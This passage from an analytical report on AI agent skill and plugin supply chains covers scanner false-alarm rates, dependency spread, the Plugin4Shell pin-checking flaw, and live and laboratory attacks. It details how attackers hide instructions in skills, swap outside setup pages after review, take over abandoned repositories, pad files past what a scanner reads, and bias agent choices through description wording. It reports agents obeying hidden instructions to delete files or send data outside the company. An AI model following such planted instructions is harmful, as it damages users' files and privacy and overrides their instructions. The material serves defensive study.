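The study gives good reason to think that most alarms about skills in ordinary projects are false, but much weaker reason to think that the other 2,872 pairs were safe. To check their scores, the researchers asked two reviewers to inspect 20 repositories from the flagged set. Two of the repositories had disappeared, and both reviewers judged the other 18 benign. That result is statistically compatible with up to about 15% of the flagged repositories being malicious. The check included no known attacks, so it cannot show how many attacks the method would miss.

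The method is likely to miss some harmful skills because it clears a skill based on the repository around it, which an attacker can copy. Whoever cloned Paperclip copied the whole project, so the skills would have matched the surrounding code almost perfectly. Only the metadata score, which has a lower weight, would have reflected the repository's age. Liu and colleagues found a copy of a presentation skill with three added lines that led the agent to upload the user's files. An attacker who takes over an established developer's account also gets a good metadata score.

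The model read only the first 200 lines, which creates another gap. VirusTotal found 56 malicious skills padded with 78 to 825 blank lines before the harmful instruction. Where the padding exceeded 200 lines, the instruction would lie beyond what the model read.

Holzbauer and colleagues also had to leave out every ClawHub skill, because ClawHub hosts skills without a repository. Their result therefore does not cover the marketplace where ClawHavoc took place. Among 354 skills that appeared in more than one repository, the codebase score typically varied by 15 points between repositories, so an attacker might raise a skill's score just by moving it to a different repository.

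The method costs about one cent per skill, so a marketplace could afford to use it to decide which flagged skills a person should inspect first. Using it to clear the rest without inspection would be risky.

### Why most alarms are false

When few packages are malicious, even an accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a marketplace holds 100,000 packages and 160 of them are malicious, about the rate that Liu and colleagues confirmed. A scanner that catches 95% of the malicious packages and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 152 malicious packages and 4,992 harmless ones.

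| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 152 | 4,992 | 5,144 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 94,848 | 94,856 |
| Total | 160 | 99,840 | 100,000 |

Only 152 of the 5,144 alarms are right, or about 3%. In general, the share of alarms that are right is

P = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

where π is the share of packages that are malicious (the base rate), s is the share of malicious packages that the scanner catches, and f is the share of harmless packages that it wrongly flags. When π is small, the harmless packages are so numerous that f matters far more than s. For half the alarms to be right in this example, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than about 0.15% of harmless packages.

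The same scanner's alarms would have been right much more often on ClawHub on 1 February, about 72% of the time, because 12% of the skills there were malicious.

The number of alarms is also a poor measure of the number of attacks. The scanner would raise 5,000 alarms even if the example marketplace contained no malicious packages, and the 160 malicious packages add only 144 more. The scanners that Holzbauer and colleagues compared flagged between 4% and 42% of skills, so they cannot measure a threat that affects a few skills in a thousand.

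The scanner is still useful to someone deciding whether to install a package. A randomly chosen package has a 1 in 625 chance of being malicious. An alarm raises that chance to about 1 in 34, and a clean result lowers it to about 1 in 12,000. Someone who can easily find an alternative should avoid a flagged package, even though it is probably harmless. But a marketplace that deleted every flagged package would remove about 33 harmless ones for each malicious one.

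This effect seems to be large in Liu and colleagues' results. On a test set in which half the skills were malicious, 99.6% of the skills their combined process flagged really were malicious. In the real catalogues, where malicious skills were rare, reviewers confirmed only 157 of the 762 skills (21%) that reached them after the test runs. A test can also be too small to reveal the problem. Snyk reports that its critical-level detectors raised no false alarms on 100 leading skills from skills.sh, but a sample of 100 cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which would mean about 3,000 false alarms in the example marketplace.

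### Risks inherited from other packages

All of these counts treat each skill separately, but many skills include instructions for the agent to use other skills, install ordinary software packages or connect to outside services, each of which may have further dependencies. A reviewer who reads only the first skill can miss a harmful one several steps away.

Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, mapped these dependencies across 1,434,046 skills, which they downloaded from GitHub using the SkillsMP catalogue's listings of 6 June 2026. Skill authors rarely declare dependencies in a standard form, so the researchers built a tool that looks for them in a skill's header, instructions and scripts, then traces each dependency's own dependencies. On 500 skills that two people had labelled by hand, the tool found 98% of the dependencies, and 92% of those it reported were real.

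About 36.6% of skills had at least one direct dependency. Outside services were the most common type (22.3% of skills), followed by software packages (15.5%) and other skills (8.9%). Only 1.4% of skills had a header field for declaring dependencies, and only 20% stated their own version.

Most skills inherit few packages from other skills, but some inherit many. One skill, for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95, lists no software packages itself but inherits 1,754 through the three other skills it lists. Across the whole collection, skills inherited about 72% of their links to packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and 73% of their links to packages on PyPI, the Python registry.

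To see whether malicious skills spread through dependencies, Jia and colleagues searched for skills that Koi, Snyk and Antiy had publicly reported as malicious. They found 194 skills that either had been reported or depended on one that had. Of these, 26 (13.4%) were affected only through a dependency, though the paper describes that percentage as a share of skills in general. The 194 make up about one in 7,400 of the 1.43 million skills, so known malicious skills had not spread widely through dependencies.

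Suspicious patterns spread much further. Instructions to download and run outside code appeared directly in 2,209 skills, and another 3,888 inherited them through dependencies, which nearly triples the count. Jia and colleagues treat these text-pattern matches as leads for an auditor, so the warning about false alarms applies to them too.

Jia and colleagues also traced software packages that attackers had compromised. Axios, a popular JavaScript library on npm, reached the most skills. It was a dependency of 3,413 skills, 98% of which inherited it. A skill that depends on axios has not necessarily run the compromised release. The risk comes from installation instructions that give no version number, because the agent then installs whichever version the registry serves that day.

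Jia and colleagues count both required and optional dependencies. Their figures therefore include everything a skill could bring in, which is more than an agent using it usually loads.

The study also found that taking a skill off one marketplace does not remove it from other people's projects. Copies of clawhub1, which Snyk had reported as malicious in February, were still in a public GitHub collection, where other skills could depend on them. Searching for such copies by name is unreliable because 59% of skills share a name with another skill, and nearly all shared names belong to skills with different contents.

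## Packages that change after approval: tests on live marketplaces

An agent uses a package some time after a reviewer examines it, and nobody has reviewed anything the agent fetches or updates in between.

A few days after a company's security team approves a skill for drawing charts, the author may have changed the skill's files, the repository that holds them may have a new owner, or the text may have changed on a web page that the skill's instructions direct the agent to read. Any of these changes can happen without action by the company, whose records will still list the skill as approved.

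Red Hat found that nothing in Claude Code ties a plugin to the reviewed version, so changing the files takes little effort. Whoever cloned Paperclip also relied on the gap between review and use. Undoing such a change is harder. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, users still had to delete their installed copies by hand after the skills were gone from the registry.

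A version pin should protect users if a package's files or owner change, but it cannot cover a web page outside the package. The security company AIR relied on such a page in its first public experiment.

### A skill with an outside setup page

AIR, which later reported the "improved" copies of coding skills, ran the experiment on real users and published it in June 2026. According to The Hacker News, AIR wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build a web page for the user's brand with Stitch, Google's design tool. AIR proposed it to a public GitHub collection of 156 skills, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. The skill now appeared under the collection's roughly 36,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. AIR then ran an Instagram advert aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

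The skill's files contained no harmful code. For setup, they referred the agent to documentation at a web address that looked like part of Stitch but belonged to AIR. At first the address led to Google's real documentation. Once the skill had spread, AIR replaced the page with one that told the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR. AIR counted roughly 26,000 agents this way, including some on corporate accounts.

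Every scanner AIR tried, including tools from Cisco and NVIDIA and those built into skills.sh, labelled the skill safe. These scanners examine the files they receive, and the files were harmless. A scanner that followed the link would have found Google's own text until the day AIR changed it. Anthropic's documentation already warned about skills that fetch outside pages, because those pages can change after review.

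In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) read the skill file and found that, apart from a wrong address, it contained only what a competent author would write for a new tool. Its instructions were for the agent to trust the current documentation, install whatever was missing and spare the user the technical details. A careful reviewer could have caught the wrong address by looking up who owned it, but someone searching the file for suspicious code would have had no reason to do so.

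### How much of the experiment outsiders could check

Hoppe found public traces of the experiment on GitHub, including AIR's proposal, the review and the skill file. On 23 September, three months after AIR published its report, the file was still in the collection. There is therefore evidence beyond AIR's own account for the skill's acceptance and wording.

Only AIR received the script's messages, so the count of 26,000 agents depends on AIR's own report. The Hacker News and The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* warn that nobody has independently confirmed that number or the corporate accounts. Neither article mentions whether AIR removed duplicates, such as one person running the skill on two computers.

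AIR also has a commercial reason to prefer a large number. It ended its June report by promoting its own managed marketplace. *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth* (Townsend, 2026) reports that by September the company had $50 million in funding and a product that checks skills, plugins and tool servers.

If the 26,000 figure is right, the skill did exceptionally well, since only about 1% of the skills.sh skills in Holzbauer and colleagues' data had more than 1,000 installs. The advert may account for much of the difference, but the published accounts don't separate the people it brought in from those who found the skill in the collection. The figure probably reflects a marketing campaign that used a trusted collection, so an attacker who only uploaded a skill should expect a much lower number.

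AIR's later report, *Plugin4Shell*, says the experiment "seized control of over 26,000 agents". The script only collected an email address. It is reasonable to infer that a different script could have read files or reached internal systems where an agent's permissions allowed it, but AIR did not test this on those agents, and their permissions would have varied a good deal.

### Testing on people who did not know

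The people who installed brand-landingpage as a design tool had not agreed to take part in a study. AIR nevertheless ran a script on their computers and collected a piece of personal data from each of them. Neither The Hacker News nor The Next Web mentions consent or any notice to the users afterwards.

The test was arguably still worth running. A laboratory test cannot show whether the maintainers of a real collection will accept a skill from a stranger, or whether a marketer will install it after seeing an advert. The script was harmless by design, and criminals were already using the same method with harmful scripts.

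But AIR needed real users only to measure the skill's reach, a result that nobody else can check. Without running anything on anyone's computer, it could have shown that the maintainers accepted the skill and that the scanners passed it. The script could also have measured reach by sending back a random number instead of an email address. AIR could not then have identified the corporate accounts, but those matter more to its sales than to showing whether the method works.

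The experiment also created a risk that lasts as long as the file stays in the collection with its original link. Anyone who installs the file depends on AIR to keep the page harmless and keep paying for the address. If AIR let the registration lapse, a stranger could buy the address and write their own setup instructions.

### Repositories whose owners have moved on

An attacker may not need to publish a skill. Many marketplaces list the GitHub addresses of skills without storing the skills, and an address can pass to a new owner.

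When a developer renames a GitHub account, GitHub forwards visitors from the old address to the new one, but somebody else may be able to claim the old name. They could then put different files at the address the marketplace still lists. GitHub prevents this for repositories above a certain number of downloads, but most skills are too new or too obscure to qualify. In *Context Matters*, a workshop version of their scanner study, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) looked for skills exposed in this way on skills.sh and another catalogue, SkillsDirectory.

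The researchers registered the abandoned account names and checked whether GitHub would also let them reuse the old repository names. They did not create any repositories, so the existing links kept working and no user received anything from the researchers. They found 121 skills that pointed to seven repositories open to takeover.

| | skills.sh | SkillsDirectory |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories open to takeover | 5 | 2 |
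| Skills pointing to them | 77 | 44 |
| Most stars on any of these repositories | 48 | 159 |

The true number is probably higher, because the researchers tested only repositories with at least five stars. They set this limit because GitHub accounts have to be registered by hand. But few people used these skills. On skills.sh, the median was 25 downloads and the most popular skill had 2,032. These are past downloads, and a new owner would reach only people who installed or updated the skill after the takeover.

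Holzbauer and colleagues kept the account names so that nobody else could take them, and notified the marketplaces. Their test shows that researchers can examine a live marketplace without acting on its users. That approach left them without a figure for reach, since they could count past downloads but not the agents that would have fetched the replaced files.

In *Plugin4Shell*, AIR summarizes a study it calls SkillJacking and reports that takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills affected 134,000 agents. That is nearly eight times as many skills as the academic team found. AIR does not explain there how it counted the agents, or whether they ran replaced files or had only installed one of the skills. The average of about 145 agents per skill is plausible given the download figures from skills.sh. The academic study supports AIR's claim that such takeovers are possible and does not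 contradict its numbers, but the 925 and 134,000 figures still depend on AIR's own account.

Holzbauer and colleagues recommend that marketplaces store and distribute the skills themselves, as ClawHub does. They also recommend keeping immutable snapshots and permanently retiring abandoned names. Hosting the skills would have stopped these takeovers, because the installer would not have downloaded them from GitHub. It would not have stopped brand-landingpage, whose changing part was never in the package. It also does not guarantee that the stored copy is safe, since ClawHub itself hosted the ClawHavoc skills.

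The researchers found the same instability when collecting skills for their study. Marketplace indexes listed 21,800 skills that were no longer in the repositories they pointed to, and another 188 repositories had become private or required a login. Most of these changes are presumably routine housekeeping by developers, so a marketplace cannot treat every change at a listed address as a sign of attack.

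### Placeholder domains

Instructions often include a made-up web address as a placeholder for a real one. If nobody owns the placeholder address, anyone can register it, and every document that mentions it then points to the new owner's site.

In September 2026 the company Manifold Security reported that placeholder domains in 359,000 files on GitHub and in 349 agent skills were redirecting some visitors to scams (Ahmed, 2026, *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*). Manifold observed the scams on Macs. The redirects were cloaked, so other visitors did not see the scams.

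An honest author had typed a domain name as an example, and a stranger had then bought the domain. Nobody had tampered with the skills or their repositories. Cloaking makes the problem harder to find. Checking links more often would not fix this, because a link may show a reviewer a harmless page on the same day that it sends an agent on another computer elsewhere.

Counting where the addresses appear is a poor way to judge harm, because an agent that reads a placeholder in an example will often replace it with the user's own address and never visit the site. The risk is greatest when a skill tells the agent to open the address or send data to it. Skill authors can avoid the problem entirely by using the domain names that internet standards reserve for examples, because nobody can buy them.

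### Plugin4Shell and the missing check

Version pinning is the usual defense against changes to a plugin's files or owner. A marketplace can pin a plugin with a commit hash, a 40-character identifier that the version-control system Git computes from the code and its history. If someone alters the code, the identifier changes. After a takeover, an agent that accepted only the pinned commit would either install the reviewed code or fail to install the plugin.

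On 17 September 2026 AIR disclosed a flaw it named Plugin4Shell in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. All four coding agents requested the pinned version of a plugin, but none checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore make an agent install different code while the agent's records still showed the approved version.

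The missing check is a comparison. An agent should install the code only if

id(c) = p

where p is the identifier in the pin, c is the code that arrived, and id(c) is the identifier of that code. The four agents used p to ask for the code and then installed c without working out id(c). The repair is to make the comparison after the download and stop if the two differ. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, a news report on the flaw, puts the fix at one line.

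AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the agent installs the substituted code without any action by the user. The attacker must control the repository, which limits who can use the flaw. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists three ways to gain control: a plugin author turns malicious, somebody steals a maintainer's account, or the repository gets a new owner. The third is easier when the repository has been abandoned.

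A marketplace that makes no mistakes could still expose its users, because the comparison has to happen inside the agent. AIR concedes that a marketplace can reduce the risk by restricting where its plugins are hosted, but this excludes hosts that agents officially support and does not help Gemini CLI users. GitHub's documentation for Copilot had described a pinned plugin as unaffected by later changes in the repository.

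Digital Matters explains that a marketplace's catalogue can pin an entry, so pinning is probably optional. That would explain why Red Hat found no pinning for Claude Code plugins. Plugin4Shell made no difference to plugins without a pin, because they never had the guarantee that pinning is meant to provide.

AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September.

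| Agent | Fixed version | Public record on 27 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released on 16 June | The release notes do not mention the fix |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | The list of changes includes the new check |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Digital Matters found no entry for a fix |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google moved consumer users to its successor, Antigravity CLI, in June |

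Google confirmed to AIR on 4 August that it would not fix Gemini CLI, so anyone still using it with plugins remains exposed. Copilot had no fixed version at the time of the check. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) still listed all four agents as affected on 26 October, but it was describing the original disclosure, not a new test of Copilot.

Anthropic's silence in June was defensible because three other products still had the flaw, and a release note would have shown attackers where to look. The silence was harder to defend after 17 September, because AIR had published the details by then. Digital Matters found no advisory from any of the four vendors and no CVE number, which identifies a flaw in a public catalogue that many companies use to decide which updates are urgent. The June release notes gave Claude Code users no indication that the update mattered.

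The evidence for Plugin4Shell is much stronger than the evidence for AIR's counts of agents. Anthropic confirmed its fix to AIR, and OpenAI's public changelog describes the check that AIR had said was missing. AIR's claim that the flaw left "millions of agents vulnerable" is based on an estimate of how many people use the four products, not how many had a plugin whose owner would attack them. Holzbauer and colleagues had presented the takeover problem in May, and AIR's own SkillJacking study also came before Plugin4Shell, although AIR calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability in the agent ecosystem.

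Even a working pin would not have stopped brand-landingpage, because the skill's files never changed. Signatures and lockfiles, which extend the idea of a pin, have the same limit. To cover that case, an organisation has to forbid skills from taking instructions from outside pages or keep its own reviewed copy of those pages. Both options have drawbacks. A copied setup guide, for example, goes out of date.

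### Reach and trust signals

Most people who install a skill judge it by signs such as stars, a clean scan or a place in a known collection. AIR's experiment shows that a stranger can get all three for a skill that later harms its users. The experiment involved only one attempt with one collection, so it cannot show how often maintainers accept such skills. Measuring that would require many submissions to many collections, which would make the ethical problem worse.

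Stars were the weakest of the three signs. They belonged to the whole collection, and people had given most of them before the skill existed. Stars also made little difference to scan results in Holzbauer and colleagues' data. Among skills from skills.sh repositories with more than 1,000 stars, 21.4% triggered an alarm from at least one scanner, compared with 19.3% of all skills. Because most alarms are false, these figures do not show that popular skills are as dangerous as obscure ones.

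Installing a skill from GitHub with the skills.sh tool automatically adds it to the skills.sh catalogue if the user has usage reporting switched on. The publisher does not have to log in. A listing is therefore evidence only that at least one person has installed the skill, and that person may be its author.

The live tests provide less evidence about reach. AIR's figure of 26,000 is a count of messages from a script, and its summary doesn't explain how it counted 134,000 agents. Both figures come from a company that sells protection. The only third-party user figures are download counts from skills.sh, which show 2,032 downloads for the most popular skill open to takeover. An organisation would learn more about its own exposure from a list of the packages its agents have installed, with the owner of each repository and each outside address they depend on.

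## Laboratory tests of package instructions

AIR could count the agents that ran its script, but it had no matching group of agents without the skill. In a laboratory, researchers can give an agent the same task with and without a skill to measure what the skill's text changes.

In an invented example, a company's agent has two skills. It uses one, the collector, to gather customer records for internal reports, and the other, the publisher, to post summaries on the company's website. Each skill helps only if the agent chooses it, reads it and follows its instructions. An attacker depends on the same steps, so we start with how well they work when nobody is attacking.

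### How much skills help

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks from eight fields, including natural science, finance and software engineering. The agents tried each task without skills and with skills that experts had picked for it, and a fixed program checked the results. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 percentage points (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) to 25.7 (GLM 5.1).

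Natural science tasks gained the most, at 28.8 points, while software engineering tasks gained only 11.6, probably because models already know a lot about programming. Short, focused skills added about 19 points, while exhaustive manuals added less than one. In a separate test, three agents wrote their own skills before starting, and all three did worse than with no skills.

The average gain of 16.6 points probably overstates how much skills help. Reviewers rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the benchmark leaves out many cases where skills are useless. The experts had also already found the right skill, which is hard to do. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) object in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* that the skills fit their tasks too closely. For a task about flooding, three skills supplied the data source, the flood thresholds and the code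 for counting flood days, which together are nearly a solution. Li and colleagues did screen skills for leaked answers, but a skill can pass that check and still suit its task far better than anything a user would find on a marketplace.

Liu, Ji and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on 84 of the tasks and took away the experts' help step by step. For the later steps they built a searchable collection of 34,198 public skills. Claude Opus 4.6 got these results:

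| What the agent had | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| The experts' skills, with an order to open them all | 55.4% |
| The experts' skills, to open or ignore | 51.2% |
| The experts' skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| A search of the collection, with the experts' skills included | 40.1% |
| A search of the collection, without the experts' skills | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

A 20-point gain shrank to 3 points. The other two models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, scored lower than they did without skills, but by two points or less, which could be chance.

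Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, found even less benefit from public programming skills. They wrote ten tasks for each of 98 skills and ran every task with and without the skill on four pairings of agent and model. The average share of checks passed was 76.6% without the skill and 76.9% with it. Four skills significantly improved results, two significantly worsened them, and 92 had no detectable effect. With 98 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about five significant results, so the six found here are weak evidence by themselves.

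The records of what the agents did are more convincing. The most helpful skill led agents to use a software library that the tasks required but that agents often skipped without the skill. The most harmful one, asyncio-patterns, lowered scores by 17 points on average. Agents copied its templates even where these conflicted with the task, for instance by putting required files in the wrong place. The skill was not meant to cause harm, but its text overrode the user's instructions, which is the effect an attacker would want.

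Skills can also hurt performance by recommending a method that the agent can't manage. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash scheduled a set of exams correctly in all three attempts without skills, but ran out of time in all three with skills that favoured a more demanding technique. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time with the same skills and harness. Cheng and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses, and on 32 of 87 tasks the same skills raised the pass rate in some set-ups and lowered it in others. Some of that variation must be luck, because each set-up had only three attempts per condition.

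Cheng and colleagues also tested real marketplace skills on 23 tasks. The skill that looked most relevant raised GPT-5.5's pass rate from 36% to 42% but lowered the smaller Qwen3.5-27B's from 17% to 14%. Testing a skill with one model therefore doesn't guarantee that it will help another.

Buyers get little help in judging whether a skill will work as promised. Han and colleagues write that no standard procedure tests an individual skill before installation. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026) reports that marketplaces show a skill's name, description, category, download count and scanner verdict. None of these measures whether the skill works. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) may provide a better test. In its published design, agents must choose from an installed library, with and without memory of earlier tasks, but it had no results as of November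 2026.

### Choosing a skill by its description

Without a measure of quality, an agent has to rely largely on what the author wrote. Saha and colleagues tested how easily an author can exploit this. They took 100 of the most prominent skills on ClawHub, in five categories such as email and travel, and made four altered copies of each. Each copy worked exactly like the original, but its description had one extra sentence. Depending on the copy, the sentence exaggerated what the skill could do, urged the agent to choose it, claimed that the author actively maintained it, or vouched for its security.

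An agent built on the Hermes harness then received an ordinary request and had to choose between the original and one altered copy. If the wording made no difference, it would choose the copy half the time. Across four models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B), with 2,000 trials on each, it chose the copy 77.6% of the time. All four models preferred the altered copies, and Gemma and Qwen chose them in more than 80% of trials. The agent chose copies most often when their wording used exaggeration or urging.

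If the company in the example let its agent choose between the real publisher's package and an attacker's copy, one sentence could therefore shift the odds to more than three to one in the attacker's favour. The experiment didn't include a copy with a neutral sentence of the same length, so it doesn't show that the wording alone is responsible. Agents may prefer longer descriptions, which an attacker could also exploit.

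The 77.6% figure also applies only when the copy has already reached the final two. On a real marketplace, the copy would first have to appear in the search results, where it would compete with many skills that do different things. Saha and colleagues found that skill authors can influence this step too. Adding about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) to a skill's file raised its search score above the original's in 86% of cases with one of OpenAI's search models. In a simulation of ClawHub's ranking, which also counts downloads, altered copies with no downloads beat brand-new skills 94% of the time at launch but only 40% of the time an hour later, when the originals had begun to collect downloads. Downloads therefore give a skill some protection, and new skills were the easiest to displace.

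A skill can also bias an agent's choices after the agent loads it. *A Finger on the Scale* (2026) examines skills that change the criteria an agent uses to compare options. The user's question and the options stay the same, so a user who checked the list of options would find nothing wrong with it. Money-radar, an adviser on ClawHub that earned commissions, worked in a similar way.

### Following a harmful instruction

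An agent that has opened a skill has to decide which of the skill's instructions to follow. Most defences against prompt injection try to stop agents from obeying instructions found in data, such as an email. These defences don't fit skills well, because a skill consists of instructions that the agent is supposed to obey.

Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Inject*, hid instructions in 23 otherwise useful skills and paired them with ordinary tasks in 202 combinations. In 76 of these, the instruction was plainly harmful, such as one to delete all of the user's files. In the other 126, it could be right or wrong depending on the company's rules. For example, an instruction telling the collector to copy every finished report to an outside server would be a backup if the company had approved the server, but theft otherwise.

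Schmotz and colleagues ran each ambiguous instruction with no company policy, with a policy that allowed the action, and with one that forbade it. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each in its maker's own harness, and counted how often the agent carried out the hidden instruction. With no policy, the rate ranged from 41% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 79% for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers accept that these cases are debatable, since an agent that refused every unfamiliar backup would be of little use.

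The condition in which a policy forbids the harmful action is a fairer test of security. In a comparison of three models, that policy cut the average attack success rate from 46.8% to 26.1%, so agents still broke an explicit rule about a quarter of the time. When the attacker could also add a sentence to the skill's description, the rate under the same policy rose to 43.7%. The harness loads descriptions at the start of a session, before the agent sees the task, so one added sentence can both get the skill chosen and make the harmful instruction look like part of the skill's normal job.

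Obeying the plainly harmful instructions is a failure regardless of policy. The second column below gives the success rate for single attempts. The third shows how often at least one attempt worked when the researchers tried the same instruction in five different places in the file. The two columns are only roughly comparable because the researchers used a smaller set of instructions and different judging models for the third.

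| Model | Single attempt | At least one of five positions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |

Attackers succeeded even more often when they moved the harmful part into a script and left only a reference to it in the skill. For ambiguous instructions, this raised the success rate from 54% to 72%, often because the agent ran the script without reading it.

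The highest rates come from *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026). They started with 471 Linux commands from a public library that security teams use to test their defences. Six language models each wrote an innocent-sounding description of every command, which produced 2,826 skill files. Each file presented its command as a compulsory step before any other work. The researchers then asked two agents, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, to build a simple web application in a folder containing one of these files. Both agents could act without asking for approval.

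Gemini CLI followed the instruction in 95.5% to 96.1% of runs and Qwen Code in 71.6% to 74.0%. The lower figure in each range is the majority verdict of three judging models, and the higher one adds clear cases that the judges missed. The rates varied little with the model that wrote the description. The study had no control group with a harmless compulsory step, so it compares the two agents but doesn't show how either treats compulsory steps in general.

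The two agents differed most when the command would send data off the computer. Gemini CLI accepted 95.5% of those commands and Qwen Code 38.5%. Qwen sometimes declined a command as unrelated to building a web application, even when it hadn't noticed any danger. The agents explicitly recognized a threat in only about 2% of all runs. In most failed attacks, the agent either never mentioned the compulsory step or mentioned it and moved on.

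These percentages measure how often the agents announced that they would carry out the command, which the researchers counted as a success. The researchers could confirm that an agent had executed a command in only one of 5,629 completed runs. They attribute this to their set-up, which stopped each run after 120 seconds and restricted what the agent could write. That is plausible, but they also report that 120 seconds had been enough in early trials for the agents to either start the command or decline it. The study is good evidence that the agents were willing to comply, but almost no evidence of how often damage would have followed.

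The figure for Qwen Code is also less certain than its narrow range suggests. One judging model classified the attack as successful in 94.8% of Qwen's runs and another in 22.4%. They disagreed because Qwen often acknowledged the step without committing to it. A researcher who labelled a sample by hand estimated the rate at 70.9%, close to the majority verdict.

Yang and colleagues call their rates a lower bound on the risk, since a real attacker could use subtler wording. But they also raised the rates by wording the command to give it the highest priority and by asking the agent to review the available skills before starting. Gemini 3 Flash, running in Gemini CLI, obeyed plainly harmful instructions in 62% of attempts in Skill-Inject and about 96% in Yang and colleagues' tests, so the rate depends heavily on the design of the test.

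### Skills that do harm only together

Suppose an attacker changes the collector skill so that it files customers' personal details under "background", and changes the publisher skill so that every summary includes the background section. Each change has a plausible reason, so a reviewer who reads the skills separately might approve both. When the agent uses both skills for one task, it puts the personal details on a public website.

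In *Stealth Apart, Harm Together*, Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested attacks of this kind on real ClawHub skills. They used a team of AI agents to find skills that people would plausibly use together, rewrite them, and check that each one still looked safe on its own. In one case, three skills processed the transcript of a company's results in turn. The first moved warnings about the company's survival into a separate field for regulatory matters, the second gave that field a low weight, and the third dropped anything with a low weight. The final memo recommended buying or holding the shares and didn't mention that the company had 11 weeks of cash left.

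The finished collection has 213 cases, with about three skills in each. The researchers ran them on the OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex harnesses with eight models, three times each, and another model judged whether the final output met the attacker's aim. The attacks succeeded 89.4% of the time on average. The success rate varied little by harness but more by model. It was 76.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 80.6% for GPT-5.4, compared with about 97% for GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3 72B.

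The researchers took cases with three altered skills and restored one to its original text. The attack's success rate fell to between 13% and 18%, and restoring a second skill brought it below 10%. This shows that the harm came mainly from the combination of altered skills, and that finding one of them would usually be enough to stop it.

The 89.4% figure measures how often attacks that had already worked once worked again, including on other models and harnesses, rather than how often an attacker's first attempt would succeed. Zhu and colleagues kept a case only if the attack had worked during construction and three human reviewers had agreed on it. They revised or dropped attempts that failed. They describe the rates as a stress test and say they don't know how often people install several skills from the same attacker.

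Skills may also combine harmfully by accident. The publisher could post private details from an unaltered collector because neither developer had considered the other's skill. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) tested pairs of public skills for each harmful behaviour, with 70 pairs chosen in each of three ways: at random, by similarity to the behaviour, or by matching two skills that each supplied part of what it required. The matched pairs caused the behaviour most often. Random pairs often lacked a necessary part, and similar skills tended to duplicate each other. People install skills that work well together, so an ordinary user's collection probably falls somewhere between the random and the matched pairs.

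### Whether newer models resist better

Larger models resisted the combined attacks better than smaller ones from the same company, but Skill-Inject doesn't show the same pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, followed the fewest plainly harmful instructions of any model in the table, and the larger Sonnet 4.5 followed more than five times as many. The coding model GPT-5.2-Codex followed them more than twice as often as GPT-5.2, which is from the same generation. Schmotz and colleagues conclude that making models larger will not solve the problem.

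The newest models in these attack experiments are Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but when Dong and colleagues listed the leading models in November 2026, they named Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. A company can't use the rates above to predict how those models would respond. It also can't work out a trend by comparing older models in one study with newer models in another, because the same model can score very differently on two tests, as Gemini 3 Flash did. It would have to run the same test on each new model as it came out.

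### From a success rate to a chance of harm

In all of these experiments the researchers put the malicious skill in front of the agent. In ordinary use several other things must happen first. For a single task, the chance of harm is roughly

P(harm) = m × r × o × d

where m is the chance that an installed package is malicious, r is the chance that the agent reads the harmful instruction during the task, o is the chance that it then obeys, and d is the chance that obeying does damage. Each one assumes that the step before it has happened. Skill-Inject measures o. Yang and colleagues measure something close to it, except that they count a promise to obey.

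Suppose that 3 in 1,000 packages are malicious, about the share that ESET found, and that o is 60%. If r and d are each 50%, which is a guess, the chance of harm is

0.003 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.00045

or about 1 in 2,200. A success rate of 60% in the laboratory is compatible with a very small risk for someone who installs one package at random and uses it once.

The same calculation gives a much higher risk for someone who already has the malicious package, because m is 1 for that person. Their chance of harm is 15% per task, or about 80% over ten tasks if each task carries the same independent risk. The average risk across all users can therefore be low even though a few users face a high risk.

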